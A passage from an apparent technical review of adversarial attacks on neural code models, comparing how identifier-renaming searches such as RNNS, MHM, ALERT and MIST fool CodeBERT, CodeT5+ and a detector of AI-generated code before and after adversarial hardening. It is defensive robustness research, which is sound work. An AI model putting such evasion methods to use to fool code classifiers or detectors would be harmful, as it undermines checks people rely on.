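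The evidence for CodeGPTSensor+ has the same gap. Yin and colleagues tested both detectors on the same modified test set, so the accuracies of 0.944 and 0.969 do not show how often a direct MIST attack on CodeGPTSensor+ would succeed.

A test of this would start with programs used in neither training nor model selection. The attack then runs from the beginning against the retrained model, with new importance scores and new queries, and separately against the original model with the same budget. Because retraining can change which programs a model classifies correctly even without an attack, the main result should be the share of all test programs that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. Query counts also matter, because a defence that only makes the search need ten times as many queries is still useful when queries are expensive, though a larger budget may defeat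 it. A second attack with different names or edits would show whether the defence is specific to the first.

#### New searches against ALERT's hardened models

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test, using RNNS and MHM to attack the three CodeBERT models that Yang and colleagues had hardened. The table compares the attacks' success rates on those models with their rates on ordinary CodeBERT models in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment.

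| Task | RNNS, ordinary model | RNNS, hardened model | MHM, ordinary model | MHM, hardened model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 69.18% | 95.37% | 50.51% | 92.23% |
| Clone detection | 46.50% | 12.90% | 39.66% | 28.17% |
| Authorship attribution | 73.39% | 51.88% | 64.70% | 43.26% |

On defect detection, the hardened model classified 88% of ALERT's old examples correctly, but RNNS fooled it on 95% of programs, with fewer than half as many queries as it needed against the ordinary model. Testing only on the old examples therefore made the hardened model look robust when it was easier to attack than the ordinary one. The cause is hard to determine without the hardened model's accuracy on unmodified programs. It may have memorised the training programs and become less confident on new ones.

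The other two tasks show that fine-tuning can help against a new search. RNNS's success rate on clone detection fell by almost three quarters. The improvement on authorship is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary model was 82.57% accurate on clean code, while Yang and colleagues' starting model was 90.35% accurate.

Zhang and colleagues also hardened CodeBERT using RNNS's examples and contrastive training, which teaches a model to represent a program and its rewrite similarly. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's figure, then the retrained model's. The Java250 task is to classify Java programs by the problem they solve.

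| Task | Clean accuracy | RNNS success | MHM success | ALERT success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 63.8% → 65.1% | 69.2% → 40.5% | 50.5% → 23.7% | 52.3% → 24.5% |
| Authorship attribution | 82.6% → 90.6% | 73.4% → 19.8% | 64.7% → 23.6% | 35.0% → 14.3% |
| Java250 | 96.9% → 97.6% | 75.1% → 19.7% | 74.0% → 6.7% | 50.5% → 42.9% |

Every success rate fell, and clean accuracy rose, by eight points on authorship and slightly on the other tasks. This is the best evidence that hardening can still work against a new search, including one with a genetic stage. On defect detection, however, the hardened model still got only about 39% of functions right both before and after an RNNS attack, up from about 20%. On Java250, the defence worked very well against RNNS and MHM but barely affected ALERT.

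#### The same model under both kinds of test

Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same retrained models, using their gradient-based renaming attack on code search. The table gives the average rise in cosine similarity to the query, multiplied by 100.

| Version of CodeT5+ | Old attack | New attack on this version |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.90 | – |
| Fine-tuned on the mixture | 4.00 | 34.70 |
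| Fine-tuned without ordinary data | −22.70 | 7.14 |

Fine-tuning on the mixture removed 90% of the attack's effect when measured on the old examples, but the new attack regained most of it. Fine-tuning without ordinary data did protect the model, but it also cut search quality by more than half. The new examples made against the mixture-trained model also worked on other models, raising similarity by 29.93 on Nomic-embed-code and 22.61 on Voyage-code-3.

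This attacker could calculate gradients from the retrained model's weights, which MIST and MOAA cannot do, so a new evolutionary search might recover less. Neither study ran an NSGA-II attack against a model hardened with NSGA-II examples. Running MIST against CodeGPTSensor+ would test this, and Yin and colleagues have published their code.

If a new search succeeds, developers can add its examples to the training data and repeat the process, but each round needs a new set of attacks. Running MIST to the end on 10,000 functions with six identifiers each takes about 9.3 million queries. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) argues that adversarial training is impractical for large models such as StarCoder and CodeLlama because it is costly and requires full access to the parameters. The paper proposes ENBECOME, which needs no training and reports a certified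 boundary. The model's answer provably stays the same for any edit smaller than this boundary, so no search limited to such edits could succeed.
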